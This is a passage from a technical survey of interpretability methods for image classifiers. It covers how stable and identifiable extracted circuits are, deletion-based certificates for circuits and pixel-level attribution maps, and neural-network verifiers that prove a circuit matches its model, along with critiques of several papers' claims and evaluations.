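Even a careful search may return a different circuit when it is run on different photos. Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to extract 20 circuits per class, each from a different set of 128 photos. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits of the same class had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 150 to 178.

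A fairly large share of the connections was stable, with 34.5% recurring in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections that start from attention heads were the least stable. Zhang's masks showed a similar pattern. Two extractions that used the photos in the same order had an overlap of 0.65, compared with about 0.08 for random circuits of that size, but luck still partly determines which individual components are listed.

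In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the stated criteria. Such an explanation is called identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics. They trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

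In this tiny network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. Méloux and colleagues then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. This is partly because there are many ways to build XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

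They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the matches by changing those steps and checking that the output changed accordingly. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. So testing by intervention, which is usually recommended as an improvement on measuring accuracy alone, did not single out one algorithm either.

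As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Selecting the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, which is slightly closer to a real image classifier. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit for the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

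These counts probably overstate the problem for large classifiers. They include nested circuits, and a network with a thousand classes may have less spare capacity than one with a single task. But Méloux and colleagues are right that this needs to be shown.

Yavuz found alternatives in trained language models, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Patching a group of 12 neurons with their activations from the first step ("which country?") often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing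 some of the results.

One interpretation of these results is that the method is defective, because a test that thousands of incompatible circuits can pass is too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that requires an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out.

The other reading is that networks contain several routes to the same answer. Żukowska and colleagues take this view and propose describing a class by a distribution over circuits. But in their own results, circuits from repeated runs became more alike as the number of photos grew from 8 to 128, which suggests that some of the variation comes from having too few photos.

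Both readings can be true of one network, and experiments on the complete model can help separate them. Suppose the watch detector had two identical dial components, each with a weight of 2. A watch lying on a table would have a margin of 2 + 2 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 2.9. Removing one dial component lowers it to 0.9, and removing both lowers it to −1.1. This is real redundancy, since either component is enough for the decision, and a full description has to mention both. The circuit {clasp A} is different, because painting over the clasp in a photo doesn't change the complete model's margin.

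Méloux and colleagues note that one could judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model, without requiring a unique explanation. That standard would suit debugging, but redundancy still matters when repairing a model, as it seems to have in the pruned skin classifier.

### Checks before relying on a circuit

Each of the following checks catches something the others can miss. Zhang ran many of them but did not compare the components' roles inside and outside the circuit or test unfamiliar kinds of photo.

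1. Compare the circuit with the model's own decisions, on photos that include the model's mistakes and photos of other classes. Report κ, and the κ of random circuits of the same size.
2. Run the same search on a nonsense task, such as labelling necklaces as watches, and on a copy of the network with random weights. If it finds equally small and accurate circuits there, the original result means little.
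3. Prevent LayerNorm from amplifying what remains, or report how much the circuit depends on it.
4. Replace the removed components in several ways: with zero, with averages and with activations from other photos. Then leave random subsets of them switched on.
5. Remove the circuit from the complete model and see whether the decision changes more than it does after removing matched components elsewhere. A pass is not proof. Removing clasp A alone would lower the necklace's margin by 3, although clasps never affect the label.
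6. Compare each important component's activations in the circuit with its activations in the complete model. If they differ, a label that fits one may not fit the other.
7. Use the circuit to predict how the complete model will respond to a new kind of photo, preferably one where it should fail, and then take that photo. Testing on more photos of the same kind is weaker, and a circuit chosen from samples can fail even between the tested points.
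8. Repeat the extraction with new photos, a new random seed and a different photo order. Report the overlap, and treat components that appear in only some runs as possible alternatives.

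## Certificates that an explanation is stable

Repeating an extraction a few times shows how much the circuit varied in those runs, but adding one unusual photo to the concept dataset might still produce a very different circuit. Anani and colleagues aim to prove that no added photo can do this. They run the extraction on many random subsets of the photos and keep only the components that appear almost every time.

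### Voting over random subsets

The technique behind this, randomised smoothing, began as a defence against people who alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A slight alteration hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of their labels. If the most common label leads by a wide enough margin, no alteration that small can overturn it. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to any network.

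Noise makes little sense for a list of separate items, such as the bytes of a computer program. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore used random deletions to protect malware detectors from attackers who overwrite, insert or delete bytes. Its guarantee is measured in edit distance, the smallest number of such changes that turns one list into another. On one collection of programs, it deleted each byte with a probability of 99.5% and classified what was left. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector, and for half the files the guarantee covered at least 137 edits.

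A concept dataset is also a list, with photos in place of bytes. Anani and colleagues certify a circuit as follows:

1. Take 50 photos of one class and delete each with probability p_del, independently of the others.
2. Run the extraction method on the remaining photos and note which components it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Work out each component's vote share, the fraction of runs that kept it.
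5. Certify a component as in the circuit if its share is above a threshold τ, and as out if its share is below 1 − τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit consists of the components certified as "in." The photos need an order only for counting edits, and the order does not affect the scores.

A thousand runs only estimate the true vote share, so step 5 uses a statistical test. With τ at 0.95, a component needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes to pass. The threshold is this high because the test allows a 0.1% chance of even one wrong decision among ResNet-101's 3,840 components. A separate batch of runs first determines whether to test each component for inclusion or exclusion, so the same votes aren't used both to choose a decision and to confirm it.

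An ordinary extraction for one class took 1.0 second on a consumer graphics card, and a certified one took 2.4 seconds. Certification is this fast because it scores the components once per photo and reuses those scores in every subset. Vi-CD could not reuse scores this way, because whether it drops a connection depends on all the photos together and on which connections it has already dropped. Certifying a Vi-CD circuit from 128 photos with the same settings would take about a hundred million runs of the model.

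### From a majority to a guarantee

If someone replaces one photo in the concept dataset, we can compare the old and new datasets by imagining the same random deletions in both, so that each run deletes either both the old photo and its replacement or neither. With probability p_del, a run deletes both, so the extraction method receives the same photos from either dataset and returns the same circuit.

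Adding or removing a photo works the same way, since an extra photo makes no difference to a run that deletes it. After r edits, the two subsets are identical whenever the run deletes all r affected photos, which has a probability of at least p_del^r. Only the remaining runs can vote differently, so

share on the edited dataset ≥ share on the original dataset − (1 − p_del^r)

Huang and colleagues prove this bound with a longer argument, by matching up the longest sequence of items that the two lists share.

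A component with a share above τ is sure to keep its majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 0.5, which means that p_del^r must be at least 1.5 − τ. Taking logarithms (and reversing the inequality, because log p_del is negative) gives the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Anani and colleagues set p_del to 0.6 and τ to 0.95 for most of their image experiments. The fraction is then log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the certified radius is 1. A share that starts above 0.95 stays above 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 after one edit, but is only guaranteed to stay above 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31 after two.

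More agreement between the runs would not increase the radius, because even a unanimous component could fall to 0.36 after two edits. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would also leave the radius at 1. At this deletion rate, the stricter threshold mainly leaves more components out of the circuit.

A larger radius requires deleting more photos. The table shows the trade-off for a threshold of 0.95.

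| Deletion probability | Certified radius | Average subset of 50 photos | Chance of an empty subset from 50 photos | Average subset of 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 20 | practically 0% | 400 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03% | 150 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 | 8% | 50 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 | 61% | 10 |

With 50 photos, accuracy fell sharply once the radius rose much above 3, and the method abstained on more than half the components at the larger radii. With 1,000 photos, circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than uncertified ones on every test. The radius can therefore be much larger than 1 with enough photos, although 59 edits is only about 6% of a 1,000-photo dataset.

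A radius of 1 guarantees that the explanation is stable when any one photo is replaced, even with a photo of a bus. But a second team that collects its own 50 photos of watches may be 50 edits away. No certificate of this kind could cover that, because 50 edits could also turn the whole dataset into photos of buses. The first of the five claims, that a second extraction would find the same explanation, usually refers to fresh photos of the same thing, so the way to test it is still to collect fresh photos and extract again.

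Anani and colleagues reran their method 40 times per class with new random deletions. The circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.97, but all 40 runs started from the same photos. This shows that 1,000 votes are enough for a repeatable result. The 0.97 can't be compared with the similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD, whose runs used different photos. In the February 2026 version of the paper, they ran a more comparable test, extracting circuits again from different collections of photos of the same classes. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than uncertified ones, at least at the circuit size where certification improved accuracy most.

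### What the proof covers

The paper's theorem states that a component certified as in or out remains so on every dataset within the certified radius. According to the summary for general readers on the paper's ICML page, the selected circuit "will not change under a bounded number of dataset edits". The proof in the appendix shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. A share of 0.55 is a majority, but a component needs a share above 0.95 to be in the certified circuit.

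The difference can matter after a single edit. Suppose an extraction method keeps only the component with the highest average activation. In each of 50 photos, the dial has an activation of 0.50 and the strap 0.49, so every run keeps the dial and the certified circuit is {dial}. Somebody then replaces one photo with another in which the dial is hidden (activation 0) and the strap is fully visible (activation 1). In any run that includes the new photo, it puts the strap ahead by 1 in total activation, and each of the other photos reduces that lead by only 0.01. The 40% of runs that include the new photo therefore keep the strap instead of the dial.

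The dial's share falls from 1 to 0.6. This is still a majority, as the proof requires, but the method now abstains on the dial. It also abstains on the strap, whose share is 0.4, so one edit has turned the certified circuit {dial} into an empty one. The theorem as worded is false in this case, although the bound behind it holds.

Stated accurately, the guarantee is still useful. On any dataset within the certified radius, a circuit made by simple majority vote would contain every component of the certified circuit, and no component could go from being certified as included to being certified as excluded. But the certified circuit could lose components on which the method now abstains and gain components on which it previously abstained.

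Huang and colleagues allow for decision thresholds other than one half, which suggests a way to prove the stronger statement. For a component's share to stay above 0.95, its original share minus (1 − p_del^r) must be above 0.95. With p_del at 0.6, even a unanimous component fails this condition for a single edit. With p_del at 0.99, a unanimous component would meet it for up to five edits, far fewer than 59.

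### Empty subsets

The published version also certifies circuits in GPT-2 for three language tasks, including choosing between two names. EAP-IG finds the connections that make up these circuits from 100 prompts. The certified radius goes up to 59, and raising it from 42 to 59 made almost no difference to accuracy. This looks remarkably stable, since it would mean that someone could replace 59 of the 100 prompts with anything without changing any certified decision.

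All radii from 42 to 59 depend on deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. A subset then contains one prompt on average, and 37% of subsets contain none. If somebody replaces 59 prompts, most subsets with exactly one prompt contain a replacement, so the original prompts could not keep a majority on their own. The formula still gives a radius of 59 because the empty subsets, which supply 37% of the votes, are the same before and after the edits.

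The guarantee therefore depends on which circuit the method returns when it has no prompts to work with. The paper gives no rule for this case, and the obvious choices have very different consequences:

- If an empty subset gives an empty circuit, no component can get more than about 63% of the votes, so the method can't certify any component as in. The reported circuits work, so this can't be what happened.
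- If an empty subset gives some default circuit, the bound holds, but only components of the default circuit can get enough votes. The certified circuit then partly reflects an arbitrary choice.
- If the method draws again until it gets at least one prompt, the bound no longer holds in its original form. The probability that the two subsets are identical after r replacements falls from p_del^r to (p_del^r − p_del^100) / (1 − p_del^100), and the radius at a threshold of 0.95 falls from 59 to 33.

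A radius of 33 would still be impressive. The problem hardly affects the main image experiments, where an average of 20 photos remain, or the largest ones, where 10 of 1,000 remain. It would affect a radius of 59 with only 50 photos, where most subsets are empty.

### How accurate certified circuits are

Anani and colleagues found that certification made circuits more accurate, although it usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, as it did for the malware detector. The table gives their results for ResNet-101 with gradient-based relevance scores. They extracted every circuit from ordinary ImageNet photos.

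| Test photos | Full model | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit | Share of channels kept, uncertified → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photos) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |

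The certified circuits were 15% to 52% smaller than the uncertified ones and more accurate on every test. The improvement was much smaller with other ways of scoring channels. When Anani and colleagues scored channels by average activation, certification raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on ImageNet and from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

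The circuits differ most from the full model on difficult photos. On at least 87% of ImageNet-A images, the certified circuit is right and the model is wrong, so the circuit can't show why the model fails there. Fidelity to the model's decisions needs separate evidence, which can also carry statistical guarantees. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, computes confidence intervals for claims of fidelity, including claims about GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names.

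High accuracy is also easier to reach on this test than it sounds, because each circuit is tested only on photos of its own class, as in the comparison of Vi-CD with faster methods. A circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

In the February version of the paper, the full model correctly labelled 83% of ImageNet photos from classes other than the circuit's own, compared with 67% for uncertified circuits and 1% for certified ones. Anani and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that a certified circuit contains only the parts needed for its own class. That is possible, but a circuit that labelled everything "digital watch" would score 0% on this test, so the result doesn't rule out the trivial explanation. Measuring how often the circuit labels photos of other things "digital watch" would settle the matter.

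The paper's result on a fifth test set, ImageNet-O, is another reason to want that number. Certified circuits score 98% on it, but the paper describes its photos as showing objects that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. Every label the classifier can give would then be wrong, so it is unclear what the 98% measures. It could even mean that the circuits assign their own class to objects that don't belong to it.

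The test on ordinary ImageNet photos also reuses the 50 photos per class from which the circuit came. ImageNet-C may have the same problem, since it consists of blurred ImageNet photos. ImageNet-A and OOD-CV consist of new photos, so results on them are better evidence that the circuits generalise. However, Anani and colleagues report the circuit size that worked best on each test set, which nobody could have known in advance. OOD-CV also covers only six of the hundred classes.

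Certified and uncertified circuits share these advantages, so the gap between their scores is more informative than either score alone. But if the test gives higher scores to circuits that are biased towards their own class, some of the gap may arise because certified circuits are more biased.

### Whether unstable components carry spurious cues

Anani and colleagues explain the gap differently, arguing that a component with split votes probably responds to something that appears in only some of the photos, such as the background or another object. Leaving out that component would make the circuit smaller and also stop the cue from causing errors on new photos.

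The digital-watch circuit fits this explanation well, since certification left out the hand and wrist channels that the uncertified version contained. In another class, the method kept channels that respond to teeth and abstained on channels that respond to birds.

Averaging over many subsets could improve a circuit by itself, so Anani and colleagues also compared certified circuits, across all the classes, with circuits that kept every component with more than half the votes, using the same 1,000 subsets. The majority circuits were better than ordinary ones, but the certified circuits were better still, by a wide margin on all five test sets. Including the components with between half and 95% of the votes therefore seems to make a circuit worse on these tests.

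This doesn't establish why the abstained channels are harmful. A channel that mainly serves another class, such as bracelets, may also respond strongly to a few watch photos and have a split vote. Removing it would raise the circuit's score on watches even if the channel didn't respond to a misleading background. Putting the abstained channels back and testing the circuit on photos of bare wrists could distinguish the two explanations. If the channels carry a spurious cue, these photos should push the label towards "digital watch".

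An explanation may be right for many channels, but it can't be right for all spurious cues, because stability depends on how common a feature is in the concept dataset. Suppose an extraction method keeps the wrist component whenever more than half the photos in a subset show a wrist, and each photo is deleted with probability 0.6. If 30 of the 50 photos show a wrist, about 84% of runs keep the component, which is too few to certify it, so the method abstains. If 45 do, almost every run keeps it, and the method certifies the wrist component as part of the circuit.

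Certification thus most reliably removes the less consistent cues. A network is more likely to learn a cue that appears in almost every photo, and certification is likely to keep such a cue. The method can also exclude real parts of an object. If only 30 of the 50 photos show the dial clearly, it abstains on the dial under the same rule.

For debugging, the abstained components may be more useful than the certified ones. They are a short list of things the model responds to in some photos of the class but not in others, which an engineer can check for possible cues. In the digital-watch example, the list would have included wrists.

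### Certified attribution maps

Changes to an image that are too small to see can drastically alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels of a map against such changes.

They first make the map binary by giving a 1 to the top K% of pixels and a 0 to the rest. Then they add random noise to the image, compute a new binary map and repeat this 100 times. They certify a pixel as important if they have enough statistical confidence that the true share of noisy images in which it gets a 1 is above a threshold τ. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and abstain on the others.

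The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ for each colour value. Changing the image by a distance R moves the centre of the noise by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers a share of τ to exactly one half when

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here Φ⁻¹(τ) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction τ of a bell curve to lie below it. Anani and colleagues mostly use a σ of 0.15 and a τ of 0.75. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, so R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

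This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows one value to change by about 26 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or every value to change by about a fifteenth of a step. The certificate covers every change within that radius, including those an attacker would choose, but these changes are all very small.

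As with circuits, the argument guarantees that a pixel keeps its majority within the radius, but not that its share stays above the 75% threshold. A share just above 75% could fall to just above 50% near the edge of the radius, and the method would then abstain on that pixel.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 ways of computing attribution maps on five networks, including one vision transformer, using 100 photos. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they put four photos of different classes into a two-by-two grid and computed a map for one class. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall inside the photo of that class, so random maps would score about 25%.

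RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the best balance between certifying many pixels and locating the right photo. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes. LRP passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. On ResNet-18, both came close to a perfect location score when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. Methods such as integrated gradients gave almost no pixels stable enough to certify when the map was computed directly at the input pixels.

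The most stable maps were among the least useful. Anani and colleagues could certify almost every pixel of the plain gradient maps computed at the last layer of the convolutional networks, but these maps located the right photo no better than chance. They show nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so noise hardly affects them.

The deletion test, which removes the pixels a map marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls, did not expose the problem. Confidence also fell steeply for the grid patterns, probably because deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the image wherever the object is. An auditor who checked only stability and this test would have approved a map that does not single out any part of the image.

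A low certification rate can also result from using too few samples. At a threshold of 0.95, the rate fell to zero for every method, including those with constant grid patterns. With 100 noisy images, even a unanimous vote has a 0.6% chance of occurring when the true share is only 0.95. The test allows an error of at most 0.1%, so no pixel could have passed. Anani and colleagues rightly conclude that such a threshold needs more samples.

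The certificate applies to the map produced by the vote, which can differ from the map an engineer would get by running the same attribution method once on the original photo. That single map has no guarantee, and a tiny change to the photo may alter it completely. The voted map summarises how the network responds to many noisy versions of the photo, so it may miss a cue that matters only in the clean photo. It may also highlight a cue that the network doesn't use. In the X-ray experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, maps often highlighted the hospital tag for models that ignored it, and a certificate would show only that this highlighting is stable.

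## Proofs that an explanation holds on every input in a region

A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model, and testing it on photos covers only those photos. A verifier can cover infinitely many images, such as all those that differ from a given photo by at most a fixed amount at every pixel. Researchers have used verifiers to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's throughout such a region, and that a set of pixels is enough to keep the label the same.

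### What a verifier does

A verifier checks whether a property, such as "the label is always 'watch'", holds for every input in the region. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

Verifiers can't run a network on infinitely many images, so they calculate bounds. They start from the range of values each pixel can have and compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each activation. If the lowest margin these ranges allow is above zero, the label can't change anywhere in the region.

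These ranges are often too wide. Most networks in this research use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose a network's margin depends on b, the change in one pixel's brightness, which lies between −1 and 1:

margin = 1.5 − ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Each ReLU is at most 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a change of label. But the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. If the verifier splits the region into b ≥ 0 and b < 0, one ReLU is 0 in each half. The margin is then at least 0.5 in both halves, so the label can't change anywhere in the region.

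Researchers call this branching. When a half remains undecided, the verifier splits it again on another neuron, so 50 undecided neurons could lead to 2^50 cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Good verifiers usually do much better because tight bounds settle many cases early, but they still need a time limit.

Eleven teams entered the annual competition for verifiers in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branching. The 2026 benchmarks included the convolutional network VGG-16 and vision transformers, so verifiers can at least attempt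 networks of realistic size, though proving something useful about them is much harder. Hadad and colleagues describe verification as routine for moderately large convolutional networks but still very difficult for transformers.

A correct proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules favour a counterexample only if the network violates the property when run in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still affect the verdict when an image lies extremely close to the boundary.

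### Comparing a circuit with its model

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees for circuits. They call a circuit input-robust if

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the region

The region consists of all images that differ from one of the chosen photos by at most ε at every pixel. The tolerance δ is the largest allowed difference in output. Components outside the circuit stay at chosen values, which are zero in the experiments.

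Their other guarantee addresses the choice of those values. A circuit is patching-robust if

|circuit(x, a) − model(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the region allows

Here x is one of the chosen photos, and a is the set of activations the removed components produce on some image in the region. The guarantee therefore covers a continuous range of replacement values, whereas zero and mean ablation each test only one.

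Verifiers normally analyse a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one. They make a copy of the model, fix the removed components in the copy, feed the same image to both halves and output both sets of logits. The verifier then has to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than δ.

Analysing the model and the circuit together can give a much tighter bound on the difference between their logits than analysing each separately. Suppose the model's logit ranges from 3 to 8 over the region and the circuit's from 2 to 7. Those ranges alone would allow a difference of 6, even if the two logits never differ by more than 1 on the same image.

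For patching robustness, the circuit's half gets the photo x, and the model's half gets any image z from the region. Extra connections copy the removed components' activations from the model's half into the circuit's half. A version with three branches checks both guarantees at once. The competition's new format for stating properties allows several networks in one property, which may eventually make this construction unnecessary.

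To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, from the last layer to the first. They remove a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. If the verifier runs out of time, they keep the component, so the final circuit can be larger than necessary.

### The gap between testing and proof

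Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using ordinary tests instead of proofs. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found by testing were input-robust. Each circuit was for three photos of one class, all of which the model labelled correctly. GTSRB is a collection of traffic signs, and the TaxiNet network estimates a number used to steer an aircraft along a runway.

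| Dataset | Components in the network | Average circuit size, tested → proved | Tested circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, tested → proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 72 filters | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 → 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 → 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 → 991 seconds |
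| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 → 180 seconds |

Most of the tested circuits failed on some input very close to the photos used to find them. All the proved circuits held, but this was guaranteed, because the method never removes a component without a proof.

The size of the failures matters too, because a search that removes as much as the tolerance allows tends to end with a circuit just under the limit, where a tiny change to the image can push it over. In the watch detector, removing the strap feature lowers the margin by 0.45 on a photo with a strap activation of 0.9, so a search with a tolerance of 0.46 would remove it. A slightly different image might raise the activation to 0.95 and the difference to 0.475. The circuit would then fail, even if it and the model both still chose "watch" by a wide margin.

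The GTSRB result suggests that this happens often, since 72% of the circuits exceeded the tolerance somewhere even within a radius of only 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that radius is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, so the region contains no other image that such a file could store.

The gap was also narrower in another MNIST experiment, which used a different criterion. The circuit had to preserve at least half of the model's original lead over the runner-up class, and 73% of the tested circuits did so throughout the region. The proved circuits were more than twice as large as the tested ones, averaging 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2, whereas in the main experiments they were only modestly larger.

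The comparison also leaves out tests on altered photos. The ordinary tests used only the three originals, but an engineer could test many slightly altered copies or run a program that searches for the most damaging alteration. This would not give a guarantee, but it might catch many of the failures in much less time than a proof.

Zero and mean ablation did somewhat better in the patching experiments, but many of their circuits still failed:

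| Dataset | Zero-ablation circuits that held | Mean-ablation circuits that held | Average circuit size, zero → proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 → 65.6 of 72 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 → 17.0 of 34 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 → 34.3 of 48 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 → 5.4 of 8 |

These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier reached no answer, which were 31% of cases for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain nine-tenths of the network's filters, so they are hardly sparse. Proving one circuit took 90 minutes on average.

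The replacement values in these experiments came from slightly altered copies of the same photo, so the test never removes a cue. Suppose a watch on a wrist gives all three components an activation of 1, and every activation stays between 0.9 and 1 in the region. If only the dial is in the circuit, the strap and wrist still have activations of at least 0.9, so the margin is between 2.2 and 2.4, within 0.2 of the model's. Even an empty circuit has a margin of at least 2.0, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.5.

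In a related experiment that required both guarantees, the search once returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. To test whether the wrist matters, the region for the replacement values would have to include photos without a wrist.

### What the guarantee depends on

An auditor needs to know the radius, tolerance, replacement values and photos used in such a proof, because changing any of them can change the circuit. A wide enough region can force the explanation to include almost the whole model. For MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of the proved circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. None of the tested circuits held at the larger radius.

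By contrast, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3.0 at a radius of 0.01 shrank the proved MNIST circuits from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. In the main classification experiments, the tolerance applied only to the logit of the correct class, so a circuit could satisfy it and still predict another class if that class's logit rose enough.

The choice of photos also matters. A circuit proved for three photos of a stop sign may fail on a fourth. The model labels all three correctly, so no region is centred on a mistake, such as calling a bracelet a watch.

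Some components may be in a circuit only because the proof has to hold across the whole region. For one photo of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found that the proved circuit contained a first-layer filter that the tested circuit lacked. The filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where an adversarial change to the photo was concentrated. This is only one example, but it suggests that a component can be necessary for the proof even if we learn little from it about how the model recognises birds.

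### How small a proved circuit can be

A circuit that includes the whole model always matches it, so a useful guarantee also has to limit the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six components. The network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and combines its components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

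- v1 = B
- v2 = v3 = A
- v4 = v5 = A XOR B
- v6 = 0

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs B. A circuit passes if it gives the same output as the network for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove without failing | All six components |
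| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes the circuit fail | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The paper gives {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is minimal only in the weakest sense, but this circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full set of six is minimal in the weakest sense but not locally minimal, because v6 is always 0 and can be removed.

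The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no components. One reads B directly, and the other calculates it from A and A XOR B. Both match the model on every input and neither has unnecessary components, so even proving that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal doesn't single out one mechanism.

Stronger kinds of minimality need many more checks. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit among n components takes about log₂(n) checks. The search puts the components in order and removes half of them. If the remaining circuit passes the check, the search removes more; otherwise it puts some back, until it finds a point where removing one more component makes the circuit fail. For ResNet-101's 3,840 channels, this takes 12 checks. Trying to remove each channel once takes 3,840 checks, and making sure the result is locally minimal could take over seven million.

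The quasi-minimal search comes from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham's 2025 paper *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable in the worst case, even for simple layered networks, and that several kinds of approximation don't help. Faster verifiers alone would therefore not make it easy to find the smallest circuit, although the results don't rule out fast methods that work on most trained networks.

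### Why adding a component can break a circuit

A search that removes components one at a time can keep components that it could safely remove together. In the watch detector with two clasp components, the two cancel, but removing only one changes the margin of a photo with a clasp by 3, so the search keeps both.

The search wouldn't get stuck if the test were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The test is not monotonic under zero ablation here, since the circuit without clasps passes and adding clasp A makes it fail.

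If the test is monotonic, one pass through the components produces a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller passing circuit that lacked some component c. When the search tried to remove c, the remaining components included that smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed. The search would then have removed c, and c would not be in the final circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test for input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region for the replacement values must contain the region for the inputs. Second, if one image gives some components one set of activations and another image gives other components another set, a single image in the region must produce both sets.

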